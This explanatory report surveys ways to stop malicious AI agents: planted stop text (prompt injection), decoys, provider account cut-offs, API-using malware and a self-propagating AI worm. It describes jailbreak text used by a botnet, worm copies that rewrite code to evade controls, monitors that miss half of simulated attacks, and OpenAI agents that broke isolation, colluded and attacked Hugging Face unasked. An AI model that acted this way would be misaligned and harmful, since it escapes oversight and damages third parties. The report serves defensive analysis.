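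The main models were Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. Each ran as an ordinary text agent, as an agent that also saw images of the pages, and as an agent with standing instructions to disregard stop text. A thirteenth agent used a version of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed.

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of stop text:

- an imitation control message, which poses as an order from the system running the agent
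- a legal notice, which bans automated visitors and cites computer-misuse laws
- AutoGuard, a text that a program picked from 100 machine-written candidates, meant to make the agent conclude that its task is unauthorised
- a string of mostly meaningless characters, which a mathematical search found by trying to make one small model refuse

The researchers put the text on the second page of every run, so every agent that got that far read it. They counted a success only if the agent stopped at once, and left out runs that the agent had already refused:

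halting rate = runs halted on reading the text / (all runs − runs refused beforehand)

For example, the imitation message halted the ordinary GPT-5.2 agent in 72.4% of runs, and the agent had already refused in another 25.1%. Excluding those refusals, the halting rate is 72.4 / 74.9, or 97%.

### Which agents stopped

| Agent and model | Imitation control message | AutoGuard | Legal notice | Character string |
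|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Grok-4.3 | 89% | 74% | 28% | 5% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 83% | 73% | 11% |
| Ordinary, Gemma 4 | 20% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| Ordinary, Qwen3.6 | 45% | 48% | 14% | 2% |
| Sees images, Grok-4.3 | 98% | 98% | 64% | 6% |
| Sees images, GPT-5.2 | 92% | 91% | 37% | 7% |
| Sees images, Gemma 4 | 17% | 26% | 14% | 1% |
| Sees images, Qwen3.6 | 76% | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| Told to disregard stop text, Grok-4.3 | 6% | 32% | 4% | 3% |
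| Told to disregard stop text, GPT-5.2 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 7% |
| Told to disregard stop text, Gemma 4 | under 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Told to disregard stop text, Qwen3.6 | 4% | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Safety training removed, Qwen3.5 | 36% | 39% | under 1% | 0% |

Averaged over the thirteen agents, AutoGuard halted 47% of runs, the imitation message 46%, the legal notice 23% and the character string 4%.

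Grok-4.3 provides the clearest evidence. It completed 93% of the harmful tasks without stop text, but the ordinary agent completed only 10% with the imitation message. GPT-5.2's results are harder to interpret because it finished only 38% of tasks without stop text, so it might have abandoned some of the others anyway. But its recorded reasoning cited the imitation message in 96% of the runs it halted. Gemma 4 almost never refused on its own, and stop text seldom made it stop.

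The averages dropped most when the agent's standing instructions were to disregard such text, falling from 63% with ordinary agents to 8% for the imitation message, and from 57% to 16% for AutoGuard. A controller who sets up an agent also writes its standing instructions, so the lower figures are a better guide to how a deliberately hostile agent would respond.

Removing the safety training made the legal notice almost completely ineffective, but the imitation message and AutoGuard still halted more than a third of runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model had lost the respect for law that the notice relies on but still followed text that looked like instructions.

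AutoGuard's average probably overstates how well it would do on new kinds of task. The program chose the text using the three milder scenarios, where the text halted the ordinary Qwen3.6 agent in about 74% of all runs, compared with 12% in the other five. The imitation message, which nobody had tuned this way, also did better on the milder scenarios (58% against 25%), so tuning explains only part of AutoGuard's gap.

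Lee and colleagues ran each combination once, and developers have released newer models since. A halt in KILLBENCH ends one task but does not remove a saved instruction that would restart the agent. All the harmful agents were working for a user who wanted the harm, so the rates could be quite different for an honest person's agent that a stranger has hijacked.

### Setting off a model's own refusals

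Tracebit, a company that sells decoy passwords and other bait for attackers, planted short texts that touch on subjects models are safety-trained to refuse, so that an attacking agent would stop working. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports 152 simulated attacks by five models on an Amazon cloud account. When a decoy secret contained such a text, the share of attacks that gained administrator rights fell from 57% to 5%, and the share that also established a lasting foothold fell from 36% to 1%.

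The effects are large, but Tracebit tested its own product in its own environment. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, objects that the method works only on models with safety training, and he expects more attackers to run models without that training on their own machines. The KILLBENCH results support his objection for text that relies on a model's values. They also suggest that other kinds of stop text might work some of the time on models without safety training.

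### Getting the text in front of the agent

In KILLBENCH, the agent was certain to read the stop text, but outside a test, a defender has to guess which pages, files or databases an unknown agent will open. Tracebit addressed this by putting the text in a decoy, a fake resource that no legitimate user needs, so anything that accesses it is suspect.

There is some evidence that attacking agents spend time on decoys. In *Perry*, Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) built emulated networks of virtual machines, including decoys, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attack them. The model ran real commands, but the companies and their data were invented. In three experiments, each with a different arrangement of decoys, it used between 88% and 92% of its commands on decoys.

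That figure measures distraction, and the evidence that the decoys prevented theft is weaker. Claude stole data in two of ten runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them. If decoys made no difference, both thefts would have fallen in the ten runs without decoys about 6% of the time by chance. Singer and colleagues also tested scripted attackers and found that decoys mostly delayed these attackers unless the defender used the alarm to remove the attackers from the network. One set of decoys slowed one scripted attacker by 49%, but another that already knew the network by only 2.5%.

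Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a weak attacker by the standards of late 2026. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. It broke into 26 of 40 vulnerable web applications when they had no defence. The researchers then added decoys and a program that sent any visitor it identified as an attacker to an isolated copy of the application. With this defence in place, Opus 4.8 broke into five of the real applications. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, broke into 20 applications without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of its 40 runs with the defence were valid.

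This defence does not need the agent to obey anything. In about half of ARTEX's runs against it, the attack succeeded against the copy rather than the original. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. The tests were easier than defending against attacks on the internet in one respect, because the program did not have to identify which requests came from the attacker. Roh and colleagues did not compare their method with blocking the same visitors.

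Decoys can fail if the attacker has an easier route. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) found that a small model ignored the decoys placed beside a real leaked key and used the key. In a second experiment with an even smaller model, the attacker stole the records in all 20 runs while the leak was open, and in none when the leak was closed or replaced with a decoy key. The decoy prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did, but it let the system identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of 20 runs.

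A decoy reaches only agents that attack the defender's own systems, so it may miss a hijacked assistant that quietly copies its owner's email to a stranger.

### Little chance to test, and a target that resists

Finding text that reliably overrides a model usually takes hundreds or thousands of attempts, guided by the model's answers, or direct access to the model's files. A defender who meets an unknown agent may see it only briefly before it moves on. The character string in KILLBENCH shows how poorly such text can transfer to other models. It halted 14% of runs in the milder scenarios on the model used to find it, and averaged 4% on the other models. The defender is better off if the agent uses an open-weight model that someone can identify, because the defender can then test on a copy.

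The agent's controller can also protect it from stop instructions. Developers train models to resist planted instructions, and anyone running an agent can add a filter. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a filter that uses a second language model to find and remove injected instructions before the agent acts on the text. It is meant to stop attacks, but a filter like this would probably remove a defender's stop instruction too.

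These objections apply most strongly to a capable agent that its controller has prepared for a long attack. Planted text might still be worth the effort if the agent has to use something the defender controls, such as a particular database or service, or if the defender has text that works on many models and that controllers cannot easily guard against. A national intelligence agency is most likely to meet these conditions, since its networks are divided into small sections and it has specialists who can prepare text in advance. Most other defenders should not rely on planted text as their main protection, and controls on computing power may protect them better.

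For hijacked agents, the closest equivalent to such a narrow point is the server they check in with, as in the Agent Commander demonstration. If the authorities seize that server's domain, they know the agents will read whatever it returns. This is the closest match to the captured channel in the Coreflood operation. But the seizure already stops new orders, so a stop instruction would mainly help to halt work an agent had already begun.

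### The cost of making agents ignore strangers

A stop instruction is a form of prompt injection, which developers train agents to resist. The imitation message worked so well on the ordinary GPT-5.2 agent because the model accepted a false claim of authority, and a criminal could make the same claim. If developers fix this weakness, honest users will be safer, but defenders will no longer be able to use it to stop agents.

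The loss matters less for hijacked agents. They have already obeyed a stranger, so they have the weakness that a stop instruction relies on, and training that removed this weakness would probably have prevented the hijacking too. An agent hijacked before its model was updated could be an exception, because it might keep trusting its own saved notes while ignoring new outside text. When a criminal has set up an agent to attack other people, better resistance to outside text helps only the criminal.

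Giving the agent a reason to stop instead of an order may avoid some of this conflict. A model could ignore commands on web pages and still decline a task once it learned that the task was unlawful. Lee and colleagues think AutoGuard works partly this way. In the longer term, they want websites to have an authenticated channel for stating limits that agents must respect. A signature would solve the problem of forged orders for companies that adopted the system, but criminals would have no reason to adopt it.

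### Stopping lawful agents by mistake

KILLBENCH also includes 250 harmless tasks, which Lee and colleagues ran only on GPT-5.2. The agent completed 79% of them with no stop text on the page. This fell to 48% with the character string, 22% with AutoGuard, 1.6% with the legal notice and 0.8% with the imitation message. Lee and colleagues compare the damage with the benefit:

cost per halt = fall in harmless tasks completed / share of harmful runs halted

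AutoGuard's text halted 50.0% of harmful runs but lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by 56.7 percentage points, a loss of 1.13 points for each percentage point of harmful runs halted. The same ratio is 1.47 for the imitation message, 2.42 for the legal notice and 4.95 for the character string. AutoGuard has the lowest ratio of the four, but it still makes most harmless tasks fail.

The trade-off would be much worse on a public page, because most visiting agents are lawful. Suppose 1,000 agents read a page and ten are harmful. At the rates for GPT-5.2, AutoGuard would halt five of the ten and spoil about 560 tasks that the other 990 would have completed. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting stop text to pages where misuse does the most harm, such as payment pages. That would spare agents that only read, but it could still block agents making payments their users want.

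Decoys should cause fewer mistakes because lawful users have no reason to touch them. But in one of Ghifiardi's tests, a lawful agent that already had the correct key found a decoy key, used it instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as a strong sign of an attack, but not proof, and responding with something reversible, like the 15-minute block in the tests. Roh and colleagues' program never sent their simulated ordinary visitor to the copy in 117 runs, but that visitor only followed links. Anyone sent to the copy by mistake would have stayed there.

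### Who may write to someone else's agent

Computer-misuse laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbid unauthorised access to computers. These laws long predate agents that take instructions from web pages, and it is not obvious how the laws apply to a sentence that someone else's agent happens to read.

The owner of a website seems to be in the strongest position, because the text is on the owner's page and the agent comes to it. KILLBENCH assumes this arrangement. Its legal notice cites both Acts and two EU laws, and asserts that an agent that continues is there without authorisation. The experiments tested whether models stop at such a notice, not whether a court would uphold it. A company that puts text in decoys on its own network is in a similar position. Someone who wants to post a stop instruction on another person's site would at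 least need that person's permission.

Some defensive text is meant to do more than stop an agent. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, tested text that makes an attacking agent give the defender control of the computer it runs on. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, also describe getting an agent to run untrusted code, which could let the defender into the attacker's systems. This looks much more like the access that the laws forbid than stopping an agent does. The computer may also belong to someone else, since criminals often work from hijacked machines.

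Police can ask a court for permission, as the FBI did for Kelihos and Emotet. But a judge would find it hard to limit a stop instruction on a public page to particular machines or to predict its effects.

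## Cutting off the model, the account or the company running the agents

An older bot follows rules built into its software, so it can keep spreading or sending spam for a while after it loses contact with its controller. An AI agent needs its model for every step, so the model's provider can stop it by cutting off access. The provider doesn't need to know where the orders come from or rely on the agent to obey a stop instruction.

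A provider can disrupt an attack by cutting off access to its model only while the attack is using that model. A controller who used a model to write malware last month doesn't need the provider to run it today. But Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, finds that some malware now connects to a commercial model while it runs, so those attacks depend on the provider for as long as they last.

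### Where someone can interrupt a request

The program that runs an agent sends each request to the model's provider over an encrypted connection, with an access key, a secret code that identifies the account to charge. The provider checks the key, runs the model on its own computers and returns the answer. Some companies route these requests through a gateway, their own program, which holds the keys and passes requests to several models.

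The owner of the computer running the agent can see that a program is contacting a provider, but usually can't see the content of its requests. Blocking the connection is easy on a server that doesn't need a language model. In an office where dozens of ordinary programs use one, the owner first has to work out which program is running the agent.

A company with a gateway can read the requests and withdraw a key. But the gateway holds many keys, which makes it worth attacking. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers breaking into exposed gateways and collecting credentials.

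The model provider has the most options. Its model may refuse a request, or a filter may block it, but the agent can try again in different words. Revoking an API key stops every agent that uses it. Closing the account cancels all its keys, and the provider may find the same person's other accounts through the payment details. If the controller rents the computers the agents run on, the hosting company can switch them off.

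The provider can close a criminal's own account without harming anyone else. But if a stranger has hijacked an honest person's agent, closing the victim's account also stops their legitimate work. In that case, the provider would do better to suspend only the affected key or session and contact the agent's operator.

### How much four malicious programs depended on a provider

The loss of a provider would affect each of these programs differently.

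| Program | What the model decided | What the controller ran without the provider | Use in a real attack | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Nothing | No separate server for orders, because OpenAI's service carried them | Confirmed in July 2025 | OpenAI disabled a key and an account |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | The next action, from a short list | No server for orders | Not confirmed | No action known |
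| x47.c | How to stay on an infected computer and hide, from a preset list | The servers that direct the bots | Not confirmed | No action known |
| ToxNetV2 | Which actions to propose to the controller | The control machine and the peer-to-peer network | Not established | No action known |

#### SesameOp

SesameOp is a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, that exchanged messages with its controller through OpenAI's service. Microsoft (2025) discovered it while investigating an intrusion in which the attackers had been inside the network for several months, apparently to spy. OpenAI offered developers an interface for building custom assistants, and it could store messages. The controller left encrypted orders there, and the backdoor collected them, ran them and posted the results in the same place.

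No model read the orders, so safety training could not have made one refuse them, and the encryption would have kept OpenAI from understanding them. Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled the key and account it believed the attacker had used. As with the Twitter botnet of 2009, the host could act once an outside analyst had examined the malware. OpenAI found that the account had made only limited use of the interface and had not used any models. An account that stores messages but never runs a model is unusual, and a provider could search for others like it.

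#### CLOSEDQUORUM

*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for the security research group Cisco Talos, describes CLOSEDQUORUM as a Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The program relies on commercial models to decide what to do next, and queries up to four in turn: DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini. Each model votes for an action, such as stealing data or making sure that the program survives a restart, and the program carries out the one with the most votes. DeepSeek's vote breaks a tie.

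A controller has to deploy the program and supply the access keys, but doesn't have to send further orders, so there is no command server whose domain the authorities could seize. The model providers could still interrupt the program by refusing its requests or closing its accounts. If none of the models answer, the program waits and tries again, according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026).

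Using four providers makes a complete cut-off much harder. Suppose each provider has an 80% chance of finding and closing its account within a week, and none of them talks to the others. The chance that all four succeed is

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

so the program would still have at least one model in 59% of cases. If the first provider to notice warned the other three, and they acted at once, the program would survive the week only if all four missed it. The chance of stopping it would then be

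1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 99.8%

The 80% figure is invented, and real providers would not be equally alert or fully independent. But the comparison suggests that providers would gain more from sharing warnings than from modest improvements in their own detection. They would also need to match the accounts, which may have nothing in common except the malware. Test versions that Fetterman examined contained the keys, so an analyst with a working copy could probably tell each provider which key to revoke.

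Fetterman links the developer to criminal forum posts about payment card fraud but has not confirmed that anyone has used the program in an attack. The publicly distributed copy contained dummy keys, so there was no account to close, and Fetterman could not watch the whole system run. Neely (2026), in *When command and control moves into model APIs*, rightly calls this evidence of a design, not of an active campaign, and adds that it does not establish what the providers can see.

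#### x47.c

The x47.c botnet would lose much less if it were cut off from its model. Its seller offers a feature that asks Grok, xAI's model, to assess an infected computer and pick from a preset list of ways to stay on it and avoid detection. Mascellino (2026), in *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods*, reports that the software uses local substitutes when Grok does not answer. Closing the xAI account would make the bots a little less adaptable, but they would still attack websites and steal passwords.

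The older methods look more useful against x47.c. Its seller advertises a choice of domain names and addresses through which the bots can find their orders, but several names can lead to the same server. Everything known about x47.c comes from the seller's advertisement, documentation, screenshots and messages, which the security company Qrator examined. Qrator found no test results supporting the seller's claim that the attacks could get past common protections, so the AI feature may also be less impressive than the seller suggests.

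#### ToxNetV2

ToxNetV2 is a peer-to-peer botnet of Linux machines in which only the control machine uses a model. Joe Security's *ToxNetV2* explains that this machine collects information about the botnet and sends it to the model, GLM-5.2, through NVIDIA's hosting service, along with text designed to keep the model from refusing. The software turns parts of the answer into proposed actions, which wait in a queue until the controller approves them. A few minor actions, such as keeping logs, can go ahead automatically.

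In this design, the whole botnet uses one account. NVIDIA could cut off the model by closing that account, but the controller could still give orders by hand and the bots could still scan for new victims. Defenders would have to disrupt the links between the bots, as they did with Kelihos.

The controller in the Trend Micro case, who used Gemini, was in a similar position. When the bots stopped connecting after a change of server, Gemini traced the problem to a conflict with the old server. Ten minutes later the controller shut the old server down, and all the bots came back. Without Gemini, the controller would have lost capable technical help, but the server would still have passed on commands.

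### Detection takes much longer than stopping

Once a provider knows which account or job to stop, it can act quickly. The time available to an attacker is

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

and the first term is usually by far the largest. In the SesameOp intrusion, the attackers had months before anyone found them, and it was the investigators on the victim's network who did so.

The best-documented case involving a working agent is the espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. Anthropic judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations worldwide, and estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over about ten days, it traced the campaign's extent and banned accounts as it identified them.

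Those ten days cover the investigation and the bans, but the attackers were already active before Anthropic noticed anything. Banning one account early might have ended part of the campaign sooner, but it might also have warned the attackers before Anthropic found the other accounts. The FBI also faced this risk with Kelihos.

Providers can sometimes detect misuse as it happens. Google Cloud reports that Google's systems recognised, in real time, a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to copy Gemini's reasoning ability. Thousands of similar prompts are easier to spot than a few requests from an infected computer, so this case is weak evidence of how quickly a provider would notice something like CLOSEDQUORUM.

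OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, states that a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is about 0.004% of the length of a ten-day investigation, so making the halt instantaneous would hardly help unless detection also became much faster. The figure applies to jobs that OpenAI runs itself, and does not show how quickly the company could find and close a criminal customer's accounts.

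### When the company runs the agents itself

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were OpenAI's own, so there was no customer to ban, and OpenAI had to notice and stop them itself. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company said the incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

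OpenAI has since changed both detection and shutdown. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI also monitors all internal use of models with tools. On 9 November it announced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

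Some alerts still go to people first. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. The staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so they must also pause it if they are still unsure. The agents could keep running for just over half an hour after the alert if the decision takes the full 30 minutes and the halt another 35 seconds.

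OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have left ample time to stop them. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what the agents had done, and the estimate is weaker evidence about agents that behave differently or hide their reasoning.

Anthropic's published test gives a better idea of how much a monitor can miss. According to Axios, the company tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, another 12 only some of the time, and the other 20 never. A halt system that depended on these alerts would not have responded to half the attacks, however quickly it worked. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

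Companies that use agents without building their own models can buy similar controls. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an Agent Kill Switch that can stop a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and block the credentials the agent needs. This is more precise than closing an account with a model provider. MuleSoft says the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the seller's own claim.

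All these systems work only if the operator wants to stop its agents, as OpenAI probably did with those on the German wiki. A criminal operator would not install a kill switch for the police to use.

### Stolen keys and spare accounts

An attacker using a stolen key looks like a legitimate customer. NIK C2, a system for controlling infected computers, can fall back on its victims' OpenAI keys to query a model, according to Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*. Raghuprasad (2026), in *NIK C2*, reports that Cisco Talos has seen it outside the laboratory. If the controller's own account is closed, the bots may therefore still be able to query the model at the victims' expense. OpenAI would have to revoke each victim's key separately, and each victim would have to replace it in every program that uses it.

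The owner of a stolen key may first notice the theft on the bill. In his report on x47.c, Mascellino cites a case in which attackers stole a key from METR and used up $600,000 of AI credit. The x47.c seller also offers an attack command that sends paid requests until the victim's credit runs out. Qrator recommends spending limits and controls on automatic top-ups. These would limit the damage from heavy use, but they would not reveal a controller who asks a model only a few questions a day.

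Controllers can also open new accounts. Google Cloud describes criminal services that register accounts automatically, rotate between them and exploit free trials. A banned account is then easy to replace. The provider can look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, but the services exist partly to hide them.

Some attackers split a task across several sessions or models, so each provider sees only a harmless-looking fragment. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* describes how they then assemble the pieces on their own computers. Warnings between providers would help less here than with CLOSEDQUORUM, because the activity in any one account may not look suspicious enough to prompt one.

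Malware can also fake a connection to a model. Akamai, an internet services company, found malware whose traffic imitated requests to a model but went to cloud functions (small programs on rented computers) that the attackers controlled. Akamai suspects the attackers chose this format because such traffic has become common. The company hosting the cloud functions, rather than a model provider, was able to cut them off, so investigators should check where an apparent model request is going before asking a model provider for help.

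SentinelOne expects the more capable criminal groups to move to open-weight models on computers they control, out of any provider's reach.

### Misuse that looks like security work

Security staff and attackers often ask a model to do the same things, such as look for weaknesses, test stolen passwords and take malware apart. Their requests may be identical, and whether a request is lawful depends on who owns the computer and whether the owner has agreed.

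Attackers exploit this by claiming to have permission. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the controller in the Trend Micro case told Gemini he was an authorised tester, and the model accepted the claim. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had also presented itself to Claude as a legitimate security company. A model cannot check such a claim from the conversation alone.

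If providers respond by refusing more requests, they also obstruct defenders. Cisco Talos reports that during the July 2026 break-in, the main cloud model that Hugging Face was using refused to analyse forensic data from the intrusion. Cisco Talos argues that each organisation should be able to choose model limits that suit its work. That would help honest security teams, but providers would first have to know which teams were honest.

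Neely points out that a provider's ban on malicious use matters only if the provider can recognise the misuse, tell it apart from security work and act in time. Keeping more records would help with the first two, but those records would also contain the private work of lawful customers. Sharing warnings between providers raises the same privacy problem, since a useful warning may reveal what a customer was doing.

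### Checking who the customer is

Banks must verify their customers' identities before opening accounts. Some researchers want similar checks, often called "know your customer" rules, for people who buy access to powerful models or rent large amounts of computing power. These checks would mainly help make bans last. Closing an account does little to stop a controller who can open another in minutes, but it would be harder for them to keep producing new identities. Verified names would also help providers link accounts controlled by the same person.

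Providers already do some of this for security work. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* describes OpenAI's Trusted Access Program and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which offer vetted users models with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity tasks. This is a reasonable answer to the problem Hugging Face had, because a company can complete the vetting before an emergency and the provider can keep stricter limits for everyone else.

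However, a passed check shows only who opened the account, not who is using it now. A key stolen from a vetted security company may even be worth more to a criminal than an ordinary key, because it unlocks a model with fewer restrictions. The provider would still have to watch for unusual use after the check.

Checks on customers could also harm lawful users. A provider would have to store identity documents, which thieves could steal, and people with good reasons for anonymity might lose access. Independent researchers and small companies may find it harder than large firms to prove that their security work is legitimate. If governments decide who qualifies, they control who can use the best tools. For a short period in June 2026, customers needed some form of US government clearance to use the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

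Checks in only one country would also leave gaps. CLOSEDQUORUM was designed to use two Chinese models, one French and one American, so a rule that bound only US companies would have affected one vote in four. Providers that did not check identities would probably attract customers whom others turned away.

Controls on computing power could reach people who run their own models. A hosting company could verify anyone who rents enough computers to run many agents, and switch the computers off if it found misuse. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security went further and proposed AI chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. Versions of the technology exist, but Axios reports that they would need to withstand serious attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

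A licence system would not cover the chips that people already own. It would also let the issuer shut down lawful users, by mistake or on purpose, and would be an obvious target for attackers. Checks on large rentals seem easier to justify, because they affect fewer people and the hosting company already has a contract with each customer. But they would miss a controller who needs only a few machines or who uses someone else's.

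Identity checks are easiest to justify when a model can do serious harm and the provider can still withdraw access. For ordinary models, they reduce the privacy of a very large number of lawful users, while a criminal can often avoid them by using a stolen key. Spending limits and faster revocation of stolen keys would be less intrusive and would also protect the customers whose accounts attackers use.

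## When agents run downloaded models on stolen computers

No model provider can cut off an agent built on an open-weight model. If the agent runs on computers it has broken into, defenders may have no rental account to close either. And if each copy chooses its own targets, they have no orders to interrupt. A worm that researchers built in 2026 comes close to this case.

### A worm that runs its own model

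A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. Most worms carry a fixed set of methods for breaking in, so defenders can stop them by repairing the flaws those methods use. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017, was one of these. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses a language model to examine each machine and work out an attack for it. Unlike AgentWorm, which spread text among agents that people had already installed, this worm brings its own agent. It needs no further orders after its release.

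The model was an open-weight one from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models. The researchers have not named the model and withheld much of the worm's design.

The researchers tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. The machines ran many versions of Linux and Windows, and each had at least one security weakness common in real companies. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released the worm from one machine and left it alone for seven days.

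On average, the worm gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network, and copied itself to 20.4, or 62%. (The paper gives 73.8% instead of 70%, which does not match its count of machines.) Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

Single attempts to take over a machine succeeded only 44% of the time, mostly because the model made mistakes in the attack code. The worm made up for this by trying again from other infected machines. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, the chance of at least one success in three would be

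1 − 0.56³ ≈ 82%

The worm had a week and still fell short of that, so some machines were probably much harder for it than others.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm used published advisories to attack them and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Because it can exploit newly published flaws, repairing one known flaw would not stop it, although this was enough to stop older worms. Defenders may have only days to repair a new flaw.

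However, the worm was slow. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and better models to shorten that time.

### How the test differed from the internet

The test network was easier to attack than most real ones. Every machine had a weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or anyone defending it. The worm never had to search for a few weak machines among many protected ones, so the 62% figure does not predict how much of a real company's network it would reach. However, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, and a criminal would probably add one.

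The main runs also did not test whether the worm could supply its own computing power. To run 15 tests at once, the researchers used a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network. Infected machines passed their queries back along the chain of infection to the first machine, which sent them to the pool. Disconnecting that first machine would probably have cut every copy off from the model. Guan and colleagues write that removing any single point would not stop the worm, but that is a feature of its design that the main runs did not demonstrate.

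The researchers tested the missing step separately on machines with GPUs, giving the worm the administrator password in advance. It installed a working model and started a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. Each part of the process therefore works in the laboratory, but the published runs do not show a worm running entirely on stolen GPUs for a week.

Some copies of the worm rewrote their own code after failed attempts, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine. The researchers had expected this and placed their containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach it. Defenders would also have to work from outside the infected computers, since they could not trust a kill switch on a computer the worm controls.

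*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the study as better evidence of a worm's ability to adapt than of its ability to stay hidden, which seems right.

### Amodei's warning

Three months after that study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and he puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Berkowitz (2026) reported on the essay in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* on 12 September 2026, the day it came out.

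The argument's first premise is that AI has been improving much faster since the summer of 2026, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents, during the break-in at Hugging Face, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group. That swarm did little economic damage, but Amodei is concerned about a much more capable swarm that behaves as badly.

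The warning is therefore conditional, and it covers March to September 2027. It also describes a botnet without a human controller. Police could arrest the alleged controller of Kelihos, but with a swarm like this there might be nobody to arrest, except perhaps at the company that lost control of it.

In *The agents that could take over the internet — or not*, Sabin (2026) cited a report from Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, that several attackers had switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. A botnet beyond any provider's reach is therefore a realistic concern. The article also described a worm that researchers at the company Calif had built with AI's help, which could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without a click. Helping people write a worm is a smaller step than agents running one themselves.

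Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that a swarm would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) describes disruption on that scale that happened by accident in 2024, when a faulty update from one security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Companies could recover because nobody was trying to keep their computers broken. A persistent botnet would have to hold on to its machines while their owners tried to take them back.

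### Variety, missing steps and misbehaving agents

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible and very expensive. The internet consists of many different networks and technologies, and Dhamani asks what "take over" would mean in practice.

The worm study weakens part of this objection. Differences between machines seriously hinder a worm with one fixed method, but Guan and colleagues' worm attacked Linux servers, Windows machines and small devices in the same run. The test did not cover differences in ownership and access, because it used one open network. The internet joins roughly 200,000 separately run networks, many of which block most outside connections. Dhamani's question about meaning also deserves an answer, because a swarm could do enormous damage while controlling a small fraction of the internet.

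Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, calls the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and objects that Amodei does not show how it would come about. There is now laboratory evidence for some of the steps, including breaking into varied machines, copying the agent and installing a model on a stolen GPU. Three important steps lack such evidence: finding weak targets among well-defended ones, surviving a determined response, and doing both on millions of machines.

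Amodei relies on rapid progress to fill these gaps, which is hard to test in advance. But the worm study used a small model from 2025, so it is a poor guide to the upper limit. Notch is right that the case is incomplete, but that is not evidence that the event cannot happen.

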